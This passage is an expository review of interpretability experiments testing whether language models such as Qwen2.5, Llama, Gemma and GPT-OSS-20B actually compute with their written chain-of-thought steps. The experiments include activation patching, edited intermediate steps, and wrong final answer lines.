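A low success rate for patches over the problem is therefore good evidence against a finished answer being stored there, but weak evidence against a stored sub-answer. The unchanged rate helps show whether the patch had any effect. If it had none, the success rate is near zero and the unchanged rate is near 100%. If the model uses a transplanted sub-answer, both rates are low. But both can also be low because the patch damaged the run and the model wrote a random digit. Telling these two cases apart requires counting how often the model writes 8, the output expected from a stored sub-answer.

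The tests with intermediate targets do not have this problem. When the target is the value of B, a transplanted B = 6 would make the model write 6, which is the donor's token and counts as a success. This hardly ever happened when Kudo and colleagues patched the problem's equation for B in Qwen2.5-7B. This result is their best evidence that the model did not take an early sub-answer from that equation, stronger than the corresponding result for the final answer.

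### What the fixed text leaves untested

Because the program supplies the chain, a patch over the problem cannot change which steps the chain contains. If the model wrote the chain freely, a patch over the recipient's second equation might make it copy out "B = 2 + 4" instead of "B = 1 + 3". It would then presumably write 6 for B and 8 for A, and the states in the problem would have affected the answer through the chain. Kudo and colleagues do not test this route. They contrast their method with experiments published in 2025 by Kyle Cox, who changed the hidden states over the prompt and then let the model write its chain freely.

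The fixed text also gives the model a correct source for every value it needs. Even if the model had already computed the 6 in its internal states over the problem text, it could still use "A = 2 + 4", which is closer, for the last step. The patches show which source the model uses when correct written reasoning is available, but not whether it has another.

The internal states the model depends on also vary with how much of the problem the chain repeats. In Kudo's format, the chain copies out the equation for B before solving it. Shalev Merin patched whole hidden states in this format, either at the end of B's equation in the problem or at the last token of the prompt, and the model's written value of B did not change in any of 40 pairs. The check was small and not preregistered, and a true rate of change of around 7% could still produce no changes in 40 pairs by chance.

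In the short format, the chain starts with "B = 5", and patching the end of B's equation in the problem changed the written B in 96% of pairs. The rule about the latest equation still holds, because B's only equation is in the problem. But this result means that the problem statement had a small effect in Kudo's experiments partly because the chain there copies the problem.

The 96% mostly reflects the model taking a digit to add from the problem, not a value of B it had already computed. The last token of the equation B = 2 + 3 is the 3, and replacing only the directions that encode this digit had the same effect, again in 96% of pairs. To test for a computed B, Shalev Merin took the directions that vary with B and removed whatever they share with the digit's directions. Replacing what was left changed the written B in only 2% of pairs. Without that correction, the figure was 30%, which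 would have looked like evidence that the model had already computed B.

### Answers without a chain

An early sub-answer should be easier to find when the model has to answer immediately, because it then has no written steps to rely on. Shalev Merin tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on two-step problems that the model answered correctly without writing out steps. Kudo and colleagues replaced one block at a time, which could miss a value that the model keeps in several places. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between B's equation and the answer, from the semicolon to the "=", simultaneously and after every layer.

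The pairs were also better suited to finding a sub-answer. For example, if the recipient is A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 1 and the donor is A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 0, both answers are 5, but B is 4 in the recipient and 3 in the donor. If the five tokens carry B and the model uses it, the patched recipient should compute 1 + 3 and write 4, which is not the answer to either problem. The success rate counts the corresponding answer, 8, as a failure, but in this design such an answer is the result to look for.

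The model wrote the predicted digit in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs and kept its original answer in more than 99%. Patching the token of the one digit that differed between the two equations for B gave the predicted result in 88% to 90% of pairs. So the patching method worked, and the answer depended on the digits in B's equation. But the five tokens in between did not carry B on its own.

This design cannot detect a finished answer, because moving a 5 from the donor to the recipient changes nothing if the recipient's answer is also 5. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that have the same equation for A but different values of B, which give different answers.

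| Pairs | Output if the value is carried | Output obtained by replacing the five tokens | Output obtained by replacing the differing digit's own token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer, different B | Recipient's first number combined with donor's B | 0.2–0.3% | 88–90% |
| Different answer, different B | Donor's answer | 8.1–8.3% | 99.8–99.9% |

Shalev Merin had decided in advance to count a value as carried if the rate was 10% or more, and as not carried if it was clearly below 2%. The result, about 8%, falls between these thresholds. A later, unplanned breakdown showed that most of the effect came from the "=", which produced the donor's answer in 5% to 6% of pairs when replaced alone. The other four tokens together produced it in 1% to 2%. Kudo and colleagues would count the "=" as part of the output because it belongs to the answer line. If we do the same, the problem itself accounts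 for very little of the effect. The "=" may hold the answer, or it may hold B or copies of the digits that the model then combines with the first number. This test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

The model also seems to collect the digits from the equations and combine them only in the last few layers, at the last token. Replacing a digit of B's equation at its own token still changed many answers after layer 22, but almost none after layer 23. By then, in the pairs with different answers, the token before the answer digit determined the output in 76% to 95% of cases. A memorised table of answers would produce the same pattern, though, so the model may never compute B as a separate value.

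These results fit Kudo's conclusion. Even when Qwen2.5-7B has to answer immediately, it does not compute B while reading and pass it on by itself. It would be surprising if the model did more of this work in advance when it had a whole chain to do it in.

The direct-answer results don't settle whether the model works the same way when it is about to write a chain. Patching detects only values that the output depends on, so it could miss a value that is present in the internal states over the problem but doesn't affect a chain that restates the equations. Shalev Merin concludes that the tests cannot determine whether the model holds B before it starts a chain. The direct-answer results also come from one model and one problem type with small digits, and they cover only problems that the model got right.

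A negative result like this means little unless the method can detect a hidden sub-answer when there is one. The method did so on the question about capitals, where replacing only the directions that encode the country, at the city's name, changed the answer in 79% of pairs. But the country was a strong signal, so the method might still miss a faint one.

In Shalev Merin's sticker stories, a girl receives more stickers and then uses some. Ouro-1.4B, a looped model that runs the same layers several times for each token, had to answer without writing the first total. That total was readable from the model's internal state just before the last digit of the answer. Replacing the directions for the total changed that digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions of the answer itself. However, replacing the directions for the difference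 of the first two numbers, which the problem doesn't need, changed the digit slightly more often than replacing those for the total. So it remains unclear whether the model uses the total.

### Moving states out of a chain

Another approach tests whether a hidden state taken from a written chain of thought helps the model when it is told not to write one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. They ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied the hidden state of a single token in the chain to the last token of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue freely. They repeated this for every token of the chain and about half the layers.

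| Model | Accuracy with a chain | Accuracy with a direct answer | Questions for which at least one patch works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 8.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 19.8% | 99.7% |

No one could obtain the accuracy in the last column in practice, because a chain of 200 tokens gives about 3,200 possible patches in Llama, and the experimenter needs to know the right answer to tell which ones worked. A typical patch succeeded much less often, with average rates between 18% and 35% depending on the layer and the model.

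As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each one with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors still led to the right answer in 20.7% of cases, so the content of the transferred state matters for most successful patches. But that is still an average of more than a hundred successful random vectors per question. To interpret the 99.5%, we would need to know how many questions have at least one random vector that works, and that number could be high.

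Many of the successful patches seem to have worked because they led Llama to write out its steps despite the instruction, which may explain why even a random vector can help. After a patch, Llama answered correctly 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full chain, 51.8% when it wrote mainly equations, and 10.8% when it gave only a final answer, barely more than the 8.7% it scored without a patch.

The layer results support the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, patches at the last layer succeeded most often, at 35.3%. A last-layer state passes through no further layers and later tokens cannot read it, so it can only determine the next token. If changing one token is enough to get the right answer, the model must be doing the remaining computation in the text that follows. In one example, Llama's chain had wrongly concluded that a man made $120,000 from renovating a house. A last-layer patch taken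 from the word "increases" led the model to write a short explanation that ended with the correct $70,000.

This also helps explain which tokens mattered. Patches from verbs succeeded in 41.8% of cases for Llama and 47.4% for Qwen, and patches from words for people and objects in 36.1% and 39.6%. Patches from the results of calculations succeeded in only 19.2% and 11.9%, and those from the numbers going into a calculation did about as badly or worse. Patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% for Llama). Patches from verbs and early tokens were also more likely to make the model write a full solution, whereas patches from numbers mostly made it give a number immediately.

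Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that individual states in a chain contain information for solving the task, even when the chain ends in a wrong answer. For Llama, no patch worked on six of the questions with a wrong chain, but at least one worked on each of the others. Successful patches were much rarer in wrong chains than in correct ones. A general effect of disrupting the instruction would not explain this difference by itself, but the questions with wrong chains are probably also harder, and a model that starts writing again is more likely to fail on a hard question.

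The low success rate for calculated results is consistent with Kudo's finding that the written 5 matters so much, because the two experiments put the states in different places. In Kudo's chain, the state of the 5 stays at its own token, right after "B =", and the model can use it as the value of B when processing later tokens. Mehrafarin and colleagues move a number's state to the point where the model is about to answer, where it mostly prompts the model to write a number.

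## Altering a written step and letting the model continue

Activation patching requires access to a model's hidden states. An experimenter who can only edit the text of a chain can run a simpler test. It starts from a problem that the model has solved correctly in writing. The experimenter changes one number in the chain, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue to a final answer. In the running example, the model might have to continue from this text:

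> Problem: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?
>
> Corrupted chain: B = 2 + 3, B = 7,

If the model continues with "A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 7, A = 8", it has followed the error. If it writes "A = 1 + 5, A = 6" without comment, it has ignored the error. If it writes "wait, 2 + 3 is 5", it has corrected the error. The last two continuations both end in 6, so the final answer alone doesn't distinguish them. An explicit correction shows that the altered step changed what the model wrote next, so the computation depended on that step even though the answer stayed the same.

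How the experimenter alters the chain affects the result. The 7 above contradicts the equation right before it. If the experimenter writes "B = 2 + 5, B = 7" instead, the arithmetic is correct, and only comparing the chain with the problem reveals the error. A change from 5 to 6 looks like an ordinary slip, unlike a change from 5 to 500. An early change can affect more of the later steps, while a late one leaves more correct steps before it. The experimenter can also leave the numbers unchanged and insert a sentence that asserts a wrong answer.

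### Where the test comes from

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. A second model put a mistake into one sentence of each chain of reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one example, the original chain calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model got 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. The effect varied widely by task. A score that roughly averages the share of changed answers over all positions of the mistake was 0.52 for a set of algebra word problems and 0.07 for a set of easy science questions.

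Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, but without inserting mistakes. They compared the model's answers with and without a chain and treated agreement as a sign that the chain had not mattered. Agreement was more common in larger models and on easier sums. They used this measure because it takes less compute than inserting mistakes and ranked the multiple-choice tasks in much the same order.

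Comparing a model's answers with and without a chain is a flawed measure because the result partly depends on accuracy. If a model gets 95% of sums right with a chain and 95% without one, the two answers must agree on at least 90% of the sums, whatever the chain does. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. On the multiple-choice tasks, after they corrected for weak models' tendency to pick the same letter regardless of the question, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the measure. On both two-digit and three-digit addition, the 13B version of Llama 2 changed its answers more often than the 7B and 70B versions.

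This criticism applies directly to the comparison with and without a chain, but only indirectly to inserted mistakes. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) later extended the concern to other measures in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They found that checking whether the final answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any purpose-built metric they tested. Only a language model prompted to judge the chains did better.

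### Changing a stored value

Multi-digit multiplication allows a stricter test because the experimenter can calculate exactly what the model should write if it uses the altered number. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* applies this test to its fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model. The paper's second task is to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The chain for this task is another grid, in which each cell holds the largest sum of any path to that cell. If the problem's grid starts with 15 and 5 in the first row and 41 and 61 in the second, the chain's grid starts with 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 and 117 in the second. Each new value requires only the cells above and to the left.

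Before altering any values, the researchers tested which parts of a multiplication chain the model needs. They removed all the words, so that "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" became "3*1 3 0", and trained a model on the shortened chains. It did about as well as a model trained on full chains, and sometimes better. They also replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single special token encoding the whole number. Multiplication accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on four-by-five grids fell by 9 percentage points. Because they trained a new model on each new format, the results show what a chain must contain for such a model to succeed, but not whether the original model used the words.

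The main test changed one number in each chain for multiplying two four-digit numbers, keeping the number's length and, for longer numbers, its first digit. In the step 8493 × 7, for example, a carry was changed from 2 to 4. The model then wrote 59471, as the new carry implies, instead of its earlier 59451. Its output matched the result calculated from the altered number in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. The match rate was higher on the grid problems.

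About half of the failures (1,291) were the shortcuts mentioned earlier, mostly in steps that multiply by 0 or 1. In another 767, the model failed to add the partial products correctly. It may have used the altered number in some of these and then made a slip, so 74% may underestimate how often it used the number. On the other hand, some of the altered numbers were final results that the model only had to copy.

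A high rate is unsurprising for this model because it cannot solve these problems without written steps. Its training chains also came from a program that makes no mistakes, so they contained no examples of an error followed by a correction. General-purpose models are trained on many such corrections and can solve many problems in more than one way.

### Altered steps in general-purpose models

Jia and Mu ran the test on Google's Gemma-2-9B and two other models. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operator, for instance a plus for a minus. In their example, a girl buys 3 more apples and has 5 + 3 = 8. They altered this step so that she buys 7 more and has 5 + 7 = 12.

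They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In these tests, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, a claim that the right answer was impossible, or a false analogy. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

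| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On GSM8K, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the altered step, and it rarely commented on the error. However, the share of continuations counted as ignoring the error rather than correcting it depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that labels them.

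Altered steps led to wrong answers far more often on multi-step arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, than on GSM8K. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the arithmetic steps, 64.5% of Gemma's 939 continuations ended in a wrong answer. They describe this as a sixteenfold rise from the 3.9% on GSM8K, but the GSM8K figure combines swapped operators, which led to a wrong answer in 2.6% of cases, with changed numbers, which did so in 8.6%. The appendix lists all 939 arithmetic continuations as changed numbers, so the closer comparison is between 8.6% and 64.5%, a factor of about 7.5.

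The size of the change hardly mattered. By default, Jia and Mu doubled a number and added 3. On multi-step arithmetic, adding 1 gave a rate of 68.1% and doubling gave 66.4%. On GSM8K, the rates were 6.1% and 5.9%. This is evidence against the idea that Gemma follows only small, plausible errors.

Llama showed the same contrast, with rates of about 12% on GSM8K and 78% on multi-step arithmetic. It had higher rates and lower accuracy than Gemma on all three sets of questions in the table.

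The third model, trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, followed far fewer errors on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard than the other two. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning has made it better at checking its work. Another explanation is possible, because this model reasons at length in a separate section before it writes numbered steps, and the experimenters altered only those steps. If the earlier reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from there. Within this model, the rate of wrong answers still rises as accuracy falls, from MMLU to GSM8K to BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu describe the low rate on MMLU as a reversal, but it reverses only the order of the tasks found in the other two models. They also required at least four numbered steps, which left an unusual selection of MMLU questions.

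The position of the altered step had a moderate effect. Across all of Gemma's tasks, an alteration a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% halfway and 22.5% at three quarters. A natural explanation is that an early error is carried into more steps, while a late one follows several correct results that the model can still use. The number of steps left matters: the rate was 19.7% with one or two steps to go and 41.0% with nine or more. But when Jia and Mu compared only chains with three or four steps left, the rates at the same three positions did not decline steadily (29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%). Chains with a late alteration and few steps left came disproportionately from hard tasks, so position and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

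Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states around the altered step. The best one predicted with 86% accuracy whether the continuation would end in a wrong answer. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the type of question, since errors on GSM8K rarely propagate. Jia and Mu also added the direction that a probe had found to the hidden states while the model was writing, but this did not change which errors the model followed. When they added eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error reached the right answer.

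### Does difficulty matter more than the kind of change?

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends more on its written chain as the task gets harder for the model, and that difficulty matters far more than the kind of change made to the chain. The first claim is well supported. They inserted the same five kinds of misleading text into MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard chains, and every kind caused more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the rate of wrong answers caused by the inserted text ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma is right 93% of the time, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma is right 36% of the time, the rate was 52.2%.

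The second part is harder to accept for arithmetic. Jia and Mu also inserted misleading text into GSM8K chains, this time asserting a wrong number instead of a wrong option, to separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of its type. With the earlier results, this gives four rates for Gemma.

| | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
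| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The kind of change makes little difference on GSM8K but a difference of 46 percentage points on multi-step arithmetic. Greater difficulty brings a rise of 61 points for altered numbers and 12 for misleading text. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, neither has a single effect that could be compared with the other's.

The kind of change matters when it affects something the model needs to compute the answer. Jia and Mu make this point, noting that altered numbers had slightly less effect than misleading text on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks that involve logical expressions and counting objects. They therefore treat the 46-point difference as specific to arithmetic. Arithmetic is still the relevant case here, because the question is whether written steps carry an arithmetic computation.

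Difficulty accounts for "98.8% of explained deviance", which is the main figure given for their claim. It comes from a regression that predicts whether each of 28,584 continuations ends in a wrong answer, using the kind of change (numerical or text), four levels of difficulty, and the interaction between the two. Deviance measures how badly the predictions fit the outcomes. The full regression lowers the deviance by about 3,610 compared with predicting the same probability for every continuation, and difficulty is responsible for 3,567 of that.

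So 98.8% is a share of the reduction in deviance, not of all the variation in outcomes. The starting deviance, calculated from the published rates, was about 32,000. The whole regression removes only about 11% of that, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a given continuation goes wrong.

The way the regression divides the tasks also favours difficulty. Its hardest level contains only multi-step arithmetic with altered numbers, so the regression attributes the jump to 64.5% to difficulty, although misleading text on the same task gives 18.6%. The latter figure is well below the 40.9% average for BIG-Bench Hard, which is odd for a task that is supposed to be harder than the rest. The 939 arithmetic continuations also make up only 3% of the data, so even a large effect of the kind of change there can barely alter the overall shares. Difficulty's share stayed above 96% when Jia and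 Mu entered difficulty before the kind of change, and also when they separately merged the two hardest levels, but neither variation provides a balanced comparison of numbers and text across tasks.

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model itself gets a task right. They acknowledge that this mixes the task's difficulty with the model's competence, and they use Llama's higher rates as evidence that competence matters. They count every wrong final answer as a followed error, but a model that can barely solve a problem may go wrong after any disturbance, even if it doesn't use the altered number. This would also produce higher rates on harder tasks.

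To address this, they measured what share of the words and numbers found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the average share was 38% when the answer was wrong and 27% when the model had ignored the error. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. For arithmetic, the check used for multiplication would be better, since it counts a case only if the model gives the exact wrong answer that the altered number implies.

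### Errors the model would not have made

One objection to all these experiments is that the errors were inserted rather than made by the model. When a model makes a mistake, it has assigned that mistake a fairly high probability, and may well repeat it when it checks the step. The model probably wouldn't have written the inserted number there. If it rarely follows inserted errors, that may therefore be weak evidence of what happens after its own mistakes.

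Jia and Mu accept that their alterations are not natural, but reply that they are deliberate interventions meant to isolate the effect of the text. They add that models increasingly receive wrong steps from elsewhere, such as a search tool, a retrieved document or another AI agent. This is a good reason to run the test, but it concerns robustness to outside errors, and a robust model could still rely on its own correct steps in ordinary use. Their result for numbers increased by 1 helps more because it shows that the rates do not depend on conspicuously large errors, although the model did not generate these small errors either.

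### The edit can change how the model uses the chain

The intervention may also change what it is supposed to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a study from Brown University, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote 256 chains in the model's usual style, all in one format. For 111 + 435, the central part reads:

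> 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Suppose the experimenter changes the second 511 to 611. If the model uses that number, it should write 641 next, but it did so in only 21.1% of the chains. The average across the five steps tested was 39.3%. Under the usual interpretation, these rates would mean that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

The chain contains 511 twice, though, and the edit changes only one copy. When Kang and colleagues changed both, the model wrote 641 every time.

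They then examined the model's attention, which determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums with unaltered chains and imposed them on the altered chains, forcing the model to draw information from earlier tokens as it does in a normal run. As a control, they did the same with patterns from altered chains.

| Number altered | Attention pattern | Model writes the sum implied by the altered number |
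| --- | --- | --- |
| First 511 only | Free to change | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | Free to change | 21.1% |
| Both copies | Free to change | 100% |
| Second 511 only | From unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Second 511 only | From altered chains | 14.7% |

The control was needed because imposing a pattern from another sum could itself have disrupted the model. Patterns from altered chains left the rate low, so the normal pattern caused the increase. Most likely, GPT-OSS-20B usually takes the value from the second 511 but attends elsewhere when the number looks wrong. If so, the edit test underestimates how much the model relies on this step in an unaltered chain.

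Replacing hidden states at different layers gave a similar result. The model mostly wrote the altered sum when the researchers inserted the altered number's state somewhere in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original sum when they inserted it earlier or later. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers check the number, so a later replacement goes unchecked. This may be one reason activation patching at a written digit often changes the answer while an edit to the text does not. Another is that the short chain "B = 5, A = 6" contains no second copy of the 5 to contradict the altered state.

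The effect was weaker for most of the other steps, and at the step where the total first appears, both kinds of imposed pattern lowered the rate. With other prompts, and with a different reasoning model, most steps followed the altered number almost always or almost never. The experiment shows that an edit can change how a model uses its chain, but it does not provide a correction for other results.

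Kang and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B continue freely after an altered step. In a hand-labelled sample of 60 continuations, the model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In some of the rest, it invented a step that led back to the right total. For example, after an edit changed 100 to 500 in the working for 252 + 175, it continued with "252 + 500 - 325". To produce 325, the model needed another source for the total, such as the original problem.

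They use these cases to criticise Lanham and colleagues' practice of counting how often the final answer changes. A model uses the text whether it explicitly corrects an error or follows it, but its answer changes only if it follows the error. After a correction, the model is also writing a different chain, which may depend on different steps from the chain it would have written without the edit.

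The same argument applies to Jia and Mu's result for easy problems. They call a chain decorative when the model reaches the right answer despite an altered step. But errors are presumably easier to detect on problems that are easy for the model. Gemma could rely on its written numbers equally on GSM8K and on multi-step arithmetic, yet avoid altered ones more often on GSM8K because it detects them there. Gemma does not mention the errors in its text, but this does not rule out the possibility, since attention can shift without any comment. Jia and Mu's replies concern artificial errors in general and do not address this possibility.

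Experimenters could routinely change every copy of a number in the chain, which avoids some of the conflict, but the original problem would still contradict the chain. The 100% that Kang and colleagues obtained this way shows that the model can take the value from the text when the copies agree. In an ordinary chain, the problem also agrees with the copies, so the model may be using both.

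## Telling computation from the copying of a final number

A model that takes a number from its chain can either calculate with it or repeat it. The difference matters most at the end of the chain. Many written solutions state their result twice, once in the last calculation and again in a line such as "The answer is 26". A model that reads such a solution and then has to give the answer only needs to copy a number. If an experimenter alters that number, the answer will probably change, but this shows only that the model copied it. The model may still have needed the other steps to produce the number.

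### Changing the steps and the answer separately

Liu took the first 500 test problems of GSM8K and kept those that a model had solved with a chain, which left 335 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model then received each problem with GSM8K's human-written solution, in either its original or an altered version. The prompt ended with "####", the marker that precedes the final answer in GSM8K, and the model had to answer immediately.

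The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The examples use an invented problem in which someone buys three books at 8 dollars each and a pen for 2 dollars.

| Version of the solution | Example | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 3 × 8 = 24. 24 + 2 = 26. | 100% |
| All numbers altered | 4 × 10 = 31. 31 + 3 = 33. | 7.9% |
| All numbers altered except the answer | 4 × 10 = 31. 31 + 3 = 26. | 100% |
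| Correct steps, wrong final number | 3 × 8 = 24. 24 + 2 = 33. | 7.6% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 3 × 8 = 24. | 39.9% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence | 3 × 8 = 24. The answer is determined by the steps above. | 46.1% |
| No solution | | 10.6% |

Restoring the right answer to a solution full of wrong numbers raises accuracy from 7.9% to 100%. Correcting the steps as well can't raise it further, so Liu repeated the comparison with the base version of the model, which has had no instruction training. It scored 73.5% when only the answer was correct and 75.5% when the steps were correct too, a difference that could be due to chance.

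Correct steps did not help when the final number was wrong. The model copied the wrong number in 92.4% of cases and did no better than when every number was wrong. Liu had replaced the answer everywhere it occurred, so no second copy contradicted the new number, unlike in the sums where changing one 511 left the other intact. But the model also copied wrong numbers when the right answer was still there. In another test, Liu shuffled the steps but kept the step containing the answer at the end, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Liu then added a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is 27", with a number one above or below the right answer. The model gave that number in 94.9% of cases.

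When Liu cut the solution off before the answer, the model still got 39.9% right, compared with 10.6% without any solution. Copying the last number cannot explain this, because the last remaining number was the right answer in only 5 of 308 solutions. The model must have used the remaining steps to work out what was missing. It did about as well when Liu added a closing sentence without a number, so it did better than with a wrong final number because that number was gone, not because the solution was visibly unfinished.

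In 237 of the 308 shortened solutions, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer. The model got 45.1% of these right and 22.5% of the other 71, so about 107 of its 123 correct answers needed only one more operation. It still failed on more than half of the 237, but it had to do the operation without writing it down. The overall accuracy of 39.9% therefore probably understates how much the steps would help a model that could finish the solution in writing.

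Given the same correct steps, the model answered 39.9% of problems correctly when the final number was left out and 7.6% when it was wrong. So on roughly a third of the problems, the model could have completed the calculation but copied the wrong number instead. Liu says that copying takes precedence over computation, but leaves open whether the model suppresses the calculation or never starts it.

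The number's position only partly explains the copying. When Liu added a wrong number with no words around it, Qwen copied it in 44.8% of cases. The rate was 89.3% when the number followed "the answer is", but only 20.6% when it followed "Note:". The model mostly copies numbers that are labelled as the answer. If the solution includes "the answer is 27" and the model must write the answer next, 27 is a reasonable continuation, so copying it doesn't show that the model is unable to use the steps.

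The results for Llama-3.2-1B were similar, although it completed fewer of the shortened solutions (18.3%, compared with 1.9% without a solution). Gemma-2-2B got only 60.4% right even with the unaltered solution, so its other scores are hard to interpret. In a small follow-up with larger models, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 95% when only the answer was intact and 1% when all numbers were wrong. But when a wrong answer was added, it gave that answer in only 9.5% of cases, far less often than the 1.5B model.

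Liu also let the three small models write their own chains. Qwen's answer matched the last number in its chain 97.2% of the time overall, and 94.5% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu argues that if the models computed an answer and then wrote it down, their wrong answers would match other numbers in the chain more often. That doesn't follow, because a model could use its steps, add 24 and 2 incorrectly, write 27 and then repeat 27 as its answer. The match rate is evidence of how a finished result gets into the final answer, but not of how the model obtained that result.

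### Removing or contradicting the answer line

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tests a related problem that affects studies which alter different parts of a chain to find out which steps matter most. Garcia, an independent researcher, gave Qwen2.5-3B complete GSM8K solutions that ended with "The answer is" and a number. The model scored 97% with the original solutions, 98% when he altered the first third of the steps, 97% when he altered the middle third and 21% when he altered the last third. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the last steps matter most.

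Garcia then replaced only the answer line with a sentence that contains no number. Accuracy was 96% with the other steps intact and 92% when he altered the last third, so the drop shrank from 76 percentage points to 4. Altering the middle third now had the largest effect, at 6.3 points.

The factor of 19 is less exact than it looks, because Garcia describes the comparison as one of 300 matched problems but reports accuracies for the original format from a sample of 100. The small drop may also have a simpler explanation. Some of the solutions have only four steps, so the last third may be little more than the answer line, leaving hardly any arithmetic to alter once that line is removed. The experiment shows that the original drop came mostly from damaging the stated answer, but it is weaker evidence that the late calculations didn't matter.

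Removing the answer line leaves the answer in the text if the last calculation states it, as it usually does in GSM8K solutions. This probably helps explain why the 3B model still scored 96% without that line, while Liu's 1.5B model scored 40% on solutions cut off before the answer first appeared.

The replacement sentence can itself cause problems. One version led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, the model's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.3% before any steps were altered. Garcia therefore relied on the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, altering the last third of the steps lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and 10.5 points without it.

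He also combined correct and altered steps with right and wrong answer lines. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 300 problems was as follows.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Altered steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line clearly matters more than the steps, but when that line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%. Liu found no such benefit, perhaps because he changed the answer everywhere and not only in the last line. If so, some of the 40% may come from copying the right result out of the last calculation, and it wouldn't be clean evidence of computation.

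### Larger models and wrong answer lines

Garcia gave other models correct steps followed by a wrong answer line. The table shows how often they gave the wrong answer stated there.

| Model | Follows the wrong answer line |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% |

The rows come from tests with different sample sizes and two versions of the wrong ending, so small differences mean little. The 100% for Qwen2.5-7B includes answers that match in digits but not in sign. Strict matching lowers it to 30%, though the model never gave the correct answer under either method. With the same problems and wording, Qwen2.5 models followed the wrong line in 59% of cases at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. This is better evidence that larger models are less likely to follow a wrong answer line,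 but it comes from one model family and 100 problems per model.

The two studies got different results for Qwen2.5-7B. The model followed the added wrong answer in 9.5% of cases in Liu's test and in at least 59% in Garcia's, ignoring sign errors. Both tests put a wrong statement after a largely correct solution, so details of the prompt may explain the gap. A single rate for a 7B model is therefore not very informative.

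Instruction training doesn't seem to cause the copying. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version on the same problems. The copying also doesn't depend on someone else having written the solution. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line in 69% of cases when it had written the steps itself, about as often as with the human-written solutions.

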